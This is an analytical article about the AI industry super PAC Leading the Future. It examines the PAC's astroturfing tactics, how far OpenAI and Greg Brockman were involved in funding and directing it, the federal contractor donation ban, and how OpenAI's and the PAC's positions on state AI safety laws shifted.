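The campaign targeted people who might distrust a message from an industry group. In a press release about Lorenz's article, The Tech Oversight Project (2026) said the recruiters wanted "left-of-center" influencers, including some whose followers were mostly left-leaning women interested in family life. The posts didn't disclose who was paying for them. When Lorenz asked about the left-leaning content, a Republican operative answered. The press release also describes the network as funded by OpenAI and Palantir,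 which is more than the evidence supports.

Followers would probably have wanted to know about the $5,000, because they will give some weight to a favorite parenting influencer's worry about Chinese AI if it seems to be her own. Federal rules require influencers to disclose payments for promoting a product, but it is much less clear that the rules cover a political opinion about China. The campaign may have been legal, but it still fits the description of astroturfing, which OpenAI criticized a few weeks later.

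This campaign is also harder to blame on a vendor acting alone. As Transformer noted, the agency told Lorenz that it reported directly to Vlasto. This is only the agency's account, but it fits the LTF spokesman's statement that Moffatt and Vlasto make all the network's decisions. If the agency was right, one of LTF's two leaders was overseeing a campaign that formally belonged to Build American AI.

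Build American AI seems to have paid for other influencer posts. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* described at least two dozen AI-related campaigns on X that the marketing firm Urban Legend appeared to have organized. More than 80 influencers took part, mostly without saying they were being paid. Philip Dowdell, who wrote the article, identified the posts by their shortened links, which passed through the same tracking service before reaching the promoted page. One post was labeled as an ad and named Build American AI.

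Only one post names Build American AI, and it is also the only one that properly disclosed its sponsorship. It would be wrong to blame the group for the others. Urban Legend works for many clients with conflicting aims, and one of the most common messages was that Anthropic and OpenAI were too "woke", which a group connected to OpenAI's president is unlikely to have paid for.

Johnston had earlier made a milder complaint about Build American AI's claim to have nearly a million "grassroots" supporters, because the group had built that list through heavy paid advertising. But advocacy groups of every kind recruit this way, and people who sign up after seeing an ad may sincerely agree with it. The influencers are a better example of astroturfing because their followers had no way of knowing that the opinion was paid for.

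### The anonymous X accounts

In June, Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that seemed to be on opposite sides of the AI debate. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who fear AI. The other, "John Doomer" (@JonathanDoomer), pretended to be one of them.

In posts that Lorenz and Johnston described and Obsolete quoted, an account for a character named John Doomer called supporters of AI "assimilated" and said that an AI apocalypse was less than twelve months away. The account compared Sam Altman to a caterpillar that murders insects and wears their body parts as armor. It boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to clog their data centers' cooling systems. It also replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911".

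The rifle post appeared two weeks before an attack on Altman. People associated with LTF blamed that attack on inflammatory language from AI critics, and Acutus ran articles making a similar argument. Yet a vendor paid by LTF's network had been producing the same kind of language under a false identity. Anyone who mistook John Doomer for a real activist would have thought less of real activists.

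The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* treats the posts as incitement, which is probably too strong for most of them. The dryer lint and caterpillar posts read like parody, and Politico later described the account as a strawman of what LTF thought its opponents were arguing. The rifle post is harder to excuse as a joke, and readers of a parody normally know, or can guess, which side wrote it.

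The Tech Oversight Project also says that the anonymous accounts used pictures of people with Down syndrome to mock critics of the industry, and that nearly all the amplification came from LTF's affiliates, including Vlasto and OpenAI's Jason Kwon. Sharing a post doesn't show that either of them knew who had written it. The group also calls Kwon chief operating officer when he is chief strategy officer, so its account of who shared what needs some caution.

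Transformer reported that Build American AI admitted one of its outside vendors was behind multiple anonymous accounts, but said the accounts were not a core part of its strategy. That is a weaker answer than the one LTF gave about Acutus, when it said it hadn't known, because the accounts could still have been a minor part of the strategy.

This was the second time in about six weeks that the network had blamed a vendor. The rifle post went up before the attack on Altman, which came before Johnston exposed Acutus, so at least some of the John Doomer posts were older than the first scandal and don't quite show that LTF had learned nothing from it. But Build American AI could have asked its other vendors in April what they were doing in its name. Either it didn't ask, it asked and left the accounts alone, or a vendor lied to it.

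Two other complaints about X have much less evidence behind them. Johnston suspected that the Doomer Daylight account, which had targeted him, belonged to the same operation and used AI to write its posts, but he showed no payment or admission connecting it to LTF. He also documented that bots with near-pornographic profiles, posing as a young woman called Melanie, had been boosting posts by groups that LTF supports. Someone may have paid for that, but spam bots also share political posts at random to look human, so the boosting alone doesn't show who was responsible.

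### What was public when Lehane spoke

Transformer's chronology places Lehane's interviews later in May than Lorenz's article on the influencers. When he told WP Intelligence about the tactics, he could have meant the ads, Acutus or the influencers, and very probably the FEC complaint as well. Public reports about John Doomer came out only after OpenAI's June 1 post, so he was not responding to them.

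| Practice | When it became public | State of the evidence | Public when Lehane spoke? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate ads that leave out AI | As the ads ran; Koltai's analysis followed on November 2, 2026 | Documented, and nobody disputes it | Yes, in part |
| Acutus | April 2026 | LTF admits that a vendor used the site but denies knowing about it | Yes |
| Paid influencers on Chinese AI | May 2026 | Documented by Lorenz; the agency said it reported to Vlasto | Yes |
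| Payments through new companies | May 5, 2026 | Alleged in the FEC complaint | Very probably |
| Anonymous X accounts | June 2026 | Build American AI admits that a vendor was behind them | No |
| Urban Legend influencer posts | November 16, 2026 | One labeled ad names Build American AI; nothing ties it to the others | No |

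## How far was OpenAI involved in creating and running the super PAC?

Lehane criticized LTF's tactics as if he were an outsider, but he had helped set it up, and the Brockmans had given it about a third of its money. Whether that amounts to involvement by OpenAI depends on who created LTF, who paid for it and who decides what it does. The evidence about its creation and funding is good, but the evidence about who makes its decisions is thin and consists mostly of two text messages, some interviews and the opinions of people with a stake in the answer.

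### The early talks

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in its article on LTF's creation that Brockman, Lehane and Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at a16z, took part in initial conversations earlier in 2025. According to the passage that Obsolete quotes, they discussed "the need to help shape industry-friendly policies".

Gizmodo summarizes these as conversations about founding the super PAC, which goes a little beyond the quoted words, since the three could have agreed that their industry needed friendlier policies without planning a super PAC. The talks probably did lead to LTF, because the *Journal* was explaining where it came from. It isn't clear from the passage who first suggested a super PAC, who proposed copying Fairshake or when they began discussing money.

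McCune and Lehane have much the same job, which is to pursue friendlier AI policy for their companies. That makes it hard to see Lehane's part as a private activity. OpenAI didn't name him in its June 1 post, and in his published remarks he doesn't say whether he advised LTF's founders in a personal capacity or as part of his job.

Transformer reports that Lehane was one of a group who advised on creating LTF, its two partisan affiliates and the nonprofit Build American AI. But OpenAI's spokeswoman told Transformer that neither the company nor the Brockmans had "been involved with" Build American AI. If Lehane helped to design the nonprofit, her statement is true only if his advice doesn't count as OpenAI's, or if she meant the period after it was set up. She conceded in the same reply that LTF's founders had consulted him, but she mentioned only "the PAC".

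Two critical groups credit Lehane with a much larger role, but neither shows that LTF was his idea. The Tech Oversight Project calls it his "brainchild", although the same press release says that Brockman founded it. The Revolving Door Project lists setting up LTF among Lehane's first acts at OpenAI, but he had been there for at least a year when it launched.

Lehane had helped to create Fairshake, a16z had paid for much of it and Vlasto was its spokesman, so any of them could have proposed doing the same for AI. LTF's resemblance to Fairshake therefore doesn't show that the idea was Lehane's either. Still, "consulted" seems too weak, and Zeff's "helped set up" fits the evidence best, because Lehane joined the first conversations, had helped to create the model that LTF copied and advised on every main part of the network.

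### Who chose Josh Vlasto?

People in AI policy circles think Lehane picked Vlasto to help lead LTF, according to Transformer. Neither OpenAI nor LTF denied this when its reporter asked.

Neither organization denied the story about Vlasto. Press offices often ignore questions, so the lack of a denial is usually weak evidence. It is somewhat stronger here because both organizations answered the reporter and firmly denied other points. LTF's spokesman denied that OpenAI had ever funded the network, and OpenAI's spokeswoman denied that Lehane had any current involvement. If the Vlasto story was false, they could have denied it in the same replies.

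Lehane also had good reason to think of Vlasto. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, says in a comment quoted by Obsolete that the two worked closely together on Fairshake. Calvin isn't neutral about OpenAI. Lapowsky describes how the company had a sheriff's deputy deliver a subpoena to his home during a legal fight over its restructuring. But Vlasto's job at Fairshake is public record. However, a16z would also have known him from Fairshake and could have suggested him just as easily.

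"Picked" is also ambiguous. Lehane had no known position at LTF that would have let him appoint anyone, so he may have recommended Vlasto and left the donors to agree. Even a recommendation would matter, because someone who chooses a manager whose methods he knows doesn't need to give many instructions afterwards.

The agency behind the influencer campaign said it reported directly to Vlasto. If Lehane's remark about tactics referred to that campaign, and if he chose Vlasto, he was criticizing the work of a man he had put in charge.

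OpenAI no longer disputes that Lehane took part in founding LTF, but the extent of his role is disputed. The story about Vlasto is plausible but unproven. It is also unknown whether Altman or OpenAI's board approved of Lehane's involvement. Approval from either would be the clearest sign that he was acting for the company.

### Nathan Leamer's texts

The strongest evidence against OpenAI's account of the money is a text message from inside the network. On May 3, 2026, Leamer, who runs Build American AI, texted a Transformer reporter that "for this project I'm funded by four separate entities" and added that "OpenAI is just one of them".

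The reporter later asked how Leamer, Moffatt, Vlasto and Lehane divided the work. Leamer replied that "the corporate funders all have a say", but that they dealt directly with Moffatt and Vlasto, who ran LTF, which funded his group. Obsolete dates the texts to June, when Transformer published them, but the exchange took place on May 3. The earlier date matters because OpenAI had not yet begun its public denials, and Leamer had less reason to choose his words carefully.

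Transformer writes that his inclusion of OpenAI appears to directly contradict the company. Taken literally, it contradicts both the company and LTF's spokesman, who made a similar denial.

Leamer may have meant Brockman. His second text supports this reading, because he described LTF as the body that funded his group. If so, he was referring to the people who had given LTF money, and the only large donors with a connection to OpenAI were the Brockmans. It would be natural for a political operative to call them "OpenAI", just as people in Washington say "Koch" without specifying which company, foundation or family member they mean. This shorthand is more likely because the firm and both founders of LTF's other big donor, a16z, have all given.

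Two details fit this reading poorly. The word "corporate" doesn't suit the Brockmans, who are not a corporation, though someone who thought of Brockman as OpenAI might well use it. The number four doesn't match the records of LTF's donors either. A list on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website has the same five names as the launch publicity, while nearly all the money the parent committee received in 2025 came from two sources, a16z and the Brockmans.

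Leamer could have been counting the donors to Build American AI itself, a number no outsider can check. The best reason not to dismiss his text as a slip is that LTF's recorded gift to the group was far too small to pay for its $10 million campaign, so somebody else paid for most of it.

It is still hard to believe that the money came from OpenAI. A payment would have left records at both organizations, and a single leaked invoice would have shown that both spokespeople were lying. Many OpenAI employees dislike LTF, and some talk to reporters. The company would have gained very little by taking that risk, since its president was willing to give tens of millions of dollars openly. Leamer probably named the company when he meant Brockman, but only Leamer can confirm that, and Transformer's article includes no explanation from him.

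On that reading, OpenAI didn't lie about money, but this doesn't help the company much. OpenAI says that nobody should confuse its president's donations with its own, yet the head of one of LTF's main organizations did so in writing to a journalist, and he may well have told politicians the same thing.

### Why Brockman gave, and what "personal capacity" means

Brockman told *Wired* in February 2026 that he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*. The Gizmodo article, which is openly hostile to him, cites a September 2025 Pew poll in which 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and 10 percent were more excited than concerned about AI. Brockman presented himself as an apolitical founder and said that getting AI right, so that it benefits everyone,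 was "the most important thing".

Public hostility to AI is a slightly odd reason for Brockman to fund LTF, because ads that call a candidate a "MAGA warrior" and never mention AI will not make AI more popular. The reason makes more sense if he hoped to elect politicians who would support the industry even when their voters did not.

In the same interview, Zeff reported that Brockman considered the gifts to be in service of OpenAI's founding mission. This is Zeff's paraphrase, but it is striking because Brockman was supposedly acting apart from the company. Taken alone, it doesn't prove much, since a hospital's president can give to a cancer charity because she believes in the hospital's mission without the gift coming from the hospital. Brockman's gifts differ from hers because LTF tries to shape the laws that OpenAI will have to obey, and he presumably has a great deal of his own wealth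 in OpenAI.

"Personal capacity" means only that the money belonged to Greg and Anna Brockman, which the FEC's records support. Federal law bars anyone from making a contribution in another person's name, so OpenAI could not lawfully have repaid them, and neither the Tech Oversight Project nor the Revolving Door Project accuses it of doing so. But the phrase leaves open whether the Brockmans discussed the gift with colleagues or hoped it would help the company. Lehane admits giving Brockman general advice on political spending, and Brockman himself linked the gifts to OpenAI's mission.

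Some specialists think a company should worry about such gifts even if it had no part in them. Bruce Freed is president of the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that pushes companies to disclose their political spending. Discussing the case in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026), he said that executives' contributions can pose "a serious risk to a company". He thinks a board should consider the damage to the company's reputation when an executive's personal politics overlap with its business or regulation. Fearn adds that personal politics are especially hard to separate from the company's interests when the donor is still its president, not a retired founder.

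The public evidence supports only half of Schleifer's complaint that such arrangements let a company "have it both ways". OpenAI has disowned Brockman's gift, but nothing public shows the company claiming it. Leamer and the congressional offices that Kasten described linked the money to OpenAI, but none of these people works for the company. To support the other half, Schleifer would need an example of an OpenAI lobbyist mentioning the gift in a meeting, and Obsolete, which quotes him approvingly, gives none.

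### Could OpenAI have given the money itself?

Most American companies may give a super PAC as much as they like, but federal contractors may give nothing. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* explains that *Citizens United* left this ban in place, although many people think the ruling loosened the rules for all corporations. The ban is meant to stop companies from buying government contracts with political money, or appearing to.

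Under the rules in the FEC's *Federal government contractors* (2024), a company seeking or holding a federal contract may not contribute to a super PAC, promise to contribute or make independent expenditures of its own, and nobody may ask it for a contribution. The ban starts when an agency requests proposals or when negotiations start, whichever is earlier, and lasts until the company has finished the work or negotiations have ended, whichever is later. State and local elections are exempt.

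The contractor's officers, employees and stockholders may also give from their personal assets. Greg Brockman and his wife were therefore each free to give LTF $12.5 million, however much business OpenAI did with the government. Personal gifts are the obvious lawful way for leaders of a company covered by the ban to support a super PAC, but nothing public suggests that the Brockmans gave personally for this reason.

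Whether the ban covers OpenAI depends on which of its companies deals with the government. In June 2025, two months before LTF's launch, the Defense Department awarded an agreement worth up to $200 million to OpenAI Public Sector LLC, which is legally separate from its parent. That separation could be decisive because the FEC has long applied the ban to the entity that holds a contract, and not necessarily to its parent or subsidiaries. During the 2012 campaign, the Los Angeles Times' *Federal contractors sidestep ban on giving to political committees* reported election lawyers' view that a contractor's parent company could therefore donate to a super PAC. Public Citizen, a watchdog group, asked the FEC in 2014 to clarify when it would treat related companies as a single contractor.

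If the FEC still follows that practice, the Defense Department agreement would not by itself stop OpenAI's parent company from giving to LTF. But the ban would apply to the parent if it held or was bidding for a federal contract of its own. A firm answer would require a list of all OpenAI's federal contracts and bids, showing which OpenAI entity holds or submitted each.

The courts have also left some doubt about whether the contractor ban covers gifts to super PACs. In 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban, but the case concerned individual contractors who wanted to give to candidates and parties. The judges noted that the challenge did not involve gifts to super PACs, according to Genova Burns' *DC Circuit Upholds Federal Contractor Pay-to-Play Ban* (2015), a law firm's summary. The FEC has generally enforced the ban against super PAC donors anyway. However, it doesn't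 search campaign finance reports for violations and relies on outside groups to find them and file complaints, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Guarding Against Pay-to-Play in Federal Contracts*.

How much credit OpenAI deserves for staying out of LTF depends partly on whom the ban covers. The company said it stayed out because it wanted direct oversight of its political spending. If the ban covers the whole company, OpenAI had no choice. If it covers only a subsidiary, the parent could have backed LTF openly, as Coinbase backed Fairshake, and chose not to.

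The ban is another reason to doubt the literal reading of Leamer's text. If the OpenAI entity that paid was a contractor, a gift to any of the three super PACs would have been illegal. The point is weaker for Build American AI, because the ban covers contributions to anyone "for any political purpose or use", but it is less clear that this includes money for a nonprofit's general advertising about AI policy.

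FEC records show that the Brockmans gave money to the super PAC, and they show no money from OpenAI. Leamer's texts conflict with the company's denials, probably because he was speaking loosely. The donors who paid for most of Build American AI's work in 2025 are still unknown, and only the network can identify them.

### Who decides what LTF does?

LTF says Moffatt and Vlasto alone make all decisions about candidates, policy and operations. Leamer says the funders "all have a say". Both can be true. For example, a donor could tell Vlasto that an ad is embarrassing, and Vlasto could then decide to drop it.

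Leamer wasn't in the best position to know, since by his own account the funders spoke to Moffatt and Vlasto, not to him. His text shows how someone one level below them understood the arrangement. He also didn't say how often the funders gave their views or whether they ever got what they wanted.

Lapowsky, writing several months after LTF's launch, cites the tech news site The Information as reporting that Lehane "provides informal advice" to the super PAC. The present tense is hard to reconcile with Lehane's later claim that he had given LTF no feedback on its efforts since it launched. The Information may have been describing the period around the launch, or Lehane may not have counted advice about future work as feedback on LTF's efforts. Otherwise, one of the two accounts is wrong. This is the most direct conflict in the evidence about control, but it depends on a three-word phrase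 whose source is not public.

In a May interview, Brockman said that he didn't agree with all of LTF's spending decisions, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). This supports LTF's account a little, because a donor who controlled the spending would not have had much to disagree with. It doesn't show that he had no influence, since he could have had a say in the decisions and been overruled on some of them.

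In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the way LTF kept reflecting on the company. He added that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it", according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). The "ship" could be LTF's behavior or just the trouble it was causing at OpenAI. If he meant LTF's behavior, he thought he might be able to change it but had not yet managed to. He had one obvious means of persuasion, since he and his wife had paid only half of the $50 million LTF expected from them.

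Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, has made the boldest claim about Lehane's control over LTF. In a reply to an OpenAI employee on X, quoted by Obsolete, Page wrote that LTF would not exist in its current form without Lehane, and that Lehane could kill it in its current form. He asked to be corrected if he was wrong and offered to apologize. Obsolete points out that nobody corrected him, but that is weak evidence, because employees have plenty of reasons not to argue publicly with a former company lawyer about their boss's political contacts.

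Page's point about LTF's origins fits what is known of Lehane's role, though we can't know what a16z would have built on its own. His point about killing LTF is more doubtful. Lehane isn't a donor, so he would have had to work through Brockman or Vlasto. Even if he had persuaded Brockman to stop giving, LTF could have carried on without either man, because a16z and its founders had contributed $50 million. Their first $25 million arrived three weeks before the Brockmans' gift.

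But Page's claim is easier to defend because it includes the words "in its current form". Without the Brockmans, LTF would be funded almost entirely by one venture capital firm and would have a harder time presenting itself as the voice of the AI industry. A public denunciation by OpenAI's chief lobbyist would have made that harder still. Lehane could probably have done LTF real damage, though probably not enough to end it. His actual criticism, "not so much into the tactics", was very mild.

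Some OpenAI employees have defended the company's account. Roon, a popular pseudonymous poster who works there, wrote that it was "definitely a mistake" to equate LTF with OpenAI's Global Affairs team, because the two had opposite views on some issues. His argument concerns policy more than control, and it doesn't rule out influence by Brockman, who isn't on that team. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's chief futurist, wrote that he was not aware of any relationship the company had, "as a company", with Alex Bores, LTF's main target. He didn't expect that distinction to persuade his critic, and his remark didn't address LTF's management.

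Kasten replied to Roon that people in Washington regard LTF, not Global Affairs, as OpenAI's real voice. He was describing a belief, which congressional staff could hold even if nobody at OpenAI had spoken to LTF in a year. A legislator who thinks LTF speaks for OpenAI will take its threats more seriously, so LTF benefits from OpenAI's name whether or not OpenAI has let LTF use it.

OpenAI's denial that it directs LTF doesn't quite contradict the *Journal*'s account of the early talks or the size of the Brockmans' gift, though the Revolving Door Project argues that it seems to. The denial is in the present tense, so it is compatible with Lehane's conversations in 2025, and funding a third of an organization is not the same as running it. The facts the Revolving Door Project cites make influence likely, but they don't show that OpenAI made or changed any particular decision.

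No public evidence directly shows that OpenAI influenced how LTF is run. The best indirect sign is that LTF softened its position on some state AI laws soon after OpenAI did, but the two organizations could have had separate reasons. Emails or messages between Lehane or Brockman and LTF's two managers would settle the matter, but nobody has a reason under campaign finance law to collect them.

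## Did OpenAI and the super PAC want different AI laws?

OpenAI and LTF both wanted a single set of national rules for AI companies. In 2025 they differed mostly over how to achieve this. By mid-2026 they also differed over what the rules should require. OpenAI supported outside audits and mandatory federal testing, while Build American AI, LTF's advocacy group, objected to the audits. Yet in the same weeks LTF's network endorsed two state laws that OpenAI already supported, which might reflect OpenAI's influence or have more ordinary causes.

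| Measure | What it does | OpenAI | LTF network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws (2025, defeated) | Would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI, at first for ten years | Unclear | Launched after its defeat |
| Federal preemption | Would let a federal law override state AI laws | In favor, once a full federal framework exists | In favor, in 2025 even without new federal protections |
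| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | Makes leading developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Tried to weaken it, according to a critic; later supported it | No specific position known |
| New York's RAISE Act (December 2025) | Imposes similar duties in New York | Tried to weaken it, according to the same critic; later supported it | Attacked it in November 2025, endorsed it by June 2026 |
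| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Would have shielded developers from some lawsuits over catastrophes | Supported it in April, rejected the shield in May | No position known |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | Adds yearly outside audits to the California and New York rules | Endorsed it before the vote | Endorsed it after the vote, but criticized the audits |
| National safety requirements | Would bind the most advanced developers across the country | In favor of mandatory testing and assessment | Wants a "national framework", contents unclear |

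### Two routes to a national law

The moratorium would have given the industry a single national policy by leaving the states very little to enforce. LawAI, a legal research group, writes that the moratorium would have virtually eliminated state regulation aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing". As the proposal lost support, its backers renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it from ten years to five and tied it to federal broadband money. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

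LTF launched that August and took up much the same cause. On November 17, 2025, news broke that House Republican leaders were considering another attempt at preemption, perhaps inside the annual defense bill, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. A week later LTF began its $10 million campaign for preemption. Build American AI planned television and online ads and 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week, according to an internal memo cited in CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025). Leamer had already posted a picture of himself at the White House, on the same day President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard".

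LTF wanted Congress to override state AI laws but did not insist that it replace them with strict federal rules. In TechCrunch's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*, Leamer confirmed that his group supported preemption without new federal consumer protections specific to AI. He thought existing laws, such as those against fraud, could provide enough protection. Vlasto added that state legislators often lacked technical expertise and that their laws would "slow us in the race against China".

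The campaign didn't get the law it wanted. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-friendly legal group, argued in June 2026 that preempting the states would still take a bipartisan compromise. Leamer kept pushing for preemption, and in January 2026 he joined Americans for Prosperity, Americans for Tax Reform and other conservative and free-market groups in signing a letter to Congress on the subject, published by Independent Women (2026).

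Under Lehane's plan, which he calls reverse federalism, OpenAI would persuade several large states to pass nearly identical safety laws. Lehane told Bordelon that he wanted the big states to copy one another's laws and so "de facto create a national standard". The laws would have that effect even if Congress did nothing, because the big developers all do business in those states. Congress could later copy the laws into federal law.

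Lehane took the idea from data privacy. Technology lobbyists had obtained similar privacy laws in one state after another while Congress failed to pass a federal one. Many privacy advocates thought those laws favored the industry, particularly because people could not sue under them. Lehane said that OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time. He also emphasized the role of governors, who can veto or renegotiate a bill after legislators pass it. He said California's Gavin Newsom and New York's Kathy Hochul worried that their states could lose some of the AI economy if a law was too strict. Newsom's spokeswoman denied that one company had engineered the governor's policy.

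In practice, the two plans differ in whether state AI safety laws apply before Congress passes a federal one. If LTF had won in 2025, OpenAI and its competitors would have had few or no state laws to obey, and Congress could have taken years to replace them or never done so. Under Lehane's plan, the state laws apply from the start.

But OpenAI also eventually wants preemption. In a public policy agenda on June 3, OpenAI (2026) supported overriding state laws on the most serious AI risks "with a comprehensive federal framework in place". That framework would require a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test the most capable models. A bill that combined strong federal rules with preemption could therefore satisfy OpenAI and give LTF most of what it had campaigned for. By late June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released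 a draft along those lines, the Great American AI Act.

OpenAI also turned to the states only after the industry had failed in Washington, and Bordelon describes reverse federalism as a backup strategy. Nathan Calvin of Encode told him that OpenAI had consistently worked to weaken SB 53 and had weakened the RAISE Act by pressing Hochul to align it with California's law. Calvin has clashed with OpenAI before, but his account fits Lehane's remark that he had particular success through the two governors. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, concludes that OpenAI cared less about whether states or Congress wrote the rules than about "who holds the pen". That seems a fair reading of what happened in California and New York, but it is harder to apply to Illinois.

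### OpenAI changes its position in Illinois

OpenAI's first choice in Illinois was SB 3444, a bill that would have limited lawsuits against AI developers over "critical harms", which include deaths and serious injuries. To qualify for the protection, a company had to publish safety and transparency reports and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to Tolomia's April article *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026). A company that had merely been careless could therefore have escaped liability for a disaster. Legislators were also considering a rival bill, SB 3261, and Fortune (2026) called the state OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground.

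OpenAI's endorsement of SB 3444 disappointed some of its own employees, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". In mid-May, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor" in the bill, according to a Transformer report quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026).

This is a strange thing to say about a bill OpenAI had endorsed. SB 3444 was valuable to developers because of the shield, and in return it required them to produce reports. Companies often support a bill for some of its provisions and hope to fix the rest. But if OpenAI objected to the shield, it had every reason to say so in April, before the criticism started.

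OpenAI endorsed SB 315 that same week. Legislators had announced the bill on May 13, and *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that industry lobbyists had urged them to aim for a "de facto" national standard. Lobbyists were therefore already pursuing reverse federalism in Springfield, the Illinois capital, where OpenAI and Anthropic both had lobbyists. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, supported the legislature's efforts in a statement to Capitol News Illinois.

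SB 315 copies most of its definitions and thresholds from the California and New York laws. Its main addition is the audit. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also lists stronger channels for whistleblowers inside companies. SB 315 preempts local rules by barring Illinois cities and counties from regulating AI.

OpenAI's endorsement of SB 315, which required audits, is the clearest evidence that it had changed its mind about what AI laws should contain and not just about where to lobby. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says New York's legislature originally passed a similar requirement in the RAISE Act, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy industry influence. Technology trade groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 315. Calvin told Bordelon that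 he had expected OpenAI to ask Illinois for a copy of the other two laws, without audits, and that the endorsement looked like "a deliberate reset".

OpenAI's sacrifice was limited. The auditors check whether a company follows its own published safety plan, so a company can make its audit less demanding by publishing a modest plan. By endorsing this bill instead, OpenAI gave up a shield against lawsuits, but Schweikert reports that under amendments the bill creates no new civil liability.

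Lehane explained the policy to Bordelon partly by saying that Illinois, like California and New York, was going to regulate AI whatever OpenAI did, and that the only question was "what kind" of regulation it would choose. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* suggested, less charitably, that the company "may have seen which way the wind is blowing". Lehane also said that a serious role for government would give the public more confidence in AI, and he hoped that strong rules would help to halt or reverse the growing opposition to it.

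Maio's claim that Lehane couldn't name a policy on which OpenAI and LTF disagreed is odd, because by mid-May they disagreed on at least one. LTF had spent months campaigning to override the kind of state law that OpenAI was asking more states to copy.

### Why did LTF endorse the state laws?

Build American AI announced its support for SB 315 on May 28, about two weeks after OpenAI did and shortly after the bill passed. Around the same time, LTF endorsed the RAISE Act, according to Transformer. That endorsement was more surprising, because in November 2025 LTF's managers had called Alex Bores's work on AI "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country (Newsio, *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot*, 2025), and LTF had since spent millions of dollars against him.

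Changes to the RAISE Act explain part of the reversal. LTF attacked the version the legislature passed, which required audits. By the time of the endorsement, Hochul had negotiated a milder law that closely followed California's, so LTF could sincerely have disliked the first version and accepted the second. Either endorsement is harder to reconcile with LTF's complaint about a "patchwork", which implies that New York and Illinois should not have passed AI laws at all.

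LTF also gave up little by making either endorsement, because Illinois legislators had already voted and the RAISE Act had been law since December. OpenAI, by contrast, supported SB 315 before either chamber voted, when a major developer's objection could still have reduced support for the bill. LTF might have acted much the same way if it had simply decided to accept laws it could no longer stop. Three matching state laws are also less of a patchwork than three different ones. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that they have effectively created a national compliance standard. If those laws were going to be the starting point for a federal one, LTF had some reason to be on good terms with their supporters.

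The timing of LTF's endorsement of New York's RAISE Act doesn't fit this explanation well. LTF could have endorsed the act in December, when Hochul signed it, or early in 2026, but it waited until the weeks before the primary in which it was trying to defeat Bores. Endorsing it then helped LTF answer the charge that it was punishing Bores for a safety law, so the election may explain the timing better than the bill's passage does.

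Public opinion must have had something to do with it. But the Pew poll from September 2025 shows that the public was already hostile to AI that autumn, and LTF read the public mood quite differently then. Leamer told CNBC that there was "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach. The issue probably became more urgent in the spring of 2026. Bordelon describes rising concern about catastrophic risks as companies released models capable of destructive cyberattacks, and legislators were more willing to act. OpenAI and LTF could each have concluded separately that opposing every state safety law had become a losing position. Lehane's statement that he wanted to reduce public opposition is direct evidence for this explanation in OpenAI's case, but applying it to LTF is a guess.

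OpenAI's influence is another possible explanation, and the order of events fits it well. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 after OpenAI did. LTF had attacked the RAISE Act but came out in favor of it after OpenAI named it as a model for federal law. Leamer had told a reporter that the network's corporate funders "all have a say". Transformer noted the irony that LTF seemed to be moving toward OpenAI's position just as the company was insisting it had no control over the group.

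Build American AI criticized SB 315's audit provision, which OpenAI had praised and which set the bill apart from earlier laws. That counts against the simplest version of this theory, in which someone at OpenAI told the group what to say. Influence could have worked more loosely, with LTF's managers reading OpenAI's public statements and trying not to embarrass a donor who had not yet paid his second $25 million, without anyone at OpenAI contacting them.

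On this evidence, the passage of the bills and the change in political mood would have been enough to produce both endorsements. OpenAI's example probably affected when they came, and perhaps whether LTF endorsed anything at all. There is no sign that OpenAI asked for them.

### Andreessen Horowitz and the limits of the change

Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given LTF about twice as much as the Brockmans, and they hadn't changed their position. The firm has long argued against state AI legislation, using the same "patchwork" language as LTF. The American Innovators Network, another group it backs, opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. The firm declined to comment when Transformer asked about LTF.

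So LTF's two main sources of money now disagreed about laws that LTF had to comment on. LTF supported SB 315 but attacked its audits, roughly as one would expect from a group trying to please both. The audits apply only to large developers of the most advanced models, so most of the startups in a venture capital firm's portfolio would never face one. Andreessen Horowitz may have been more worried about the precedent, because the requirement could later be extended to more companies.

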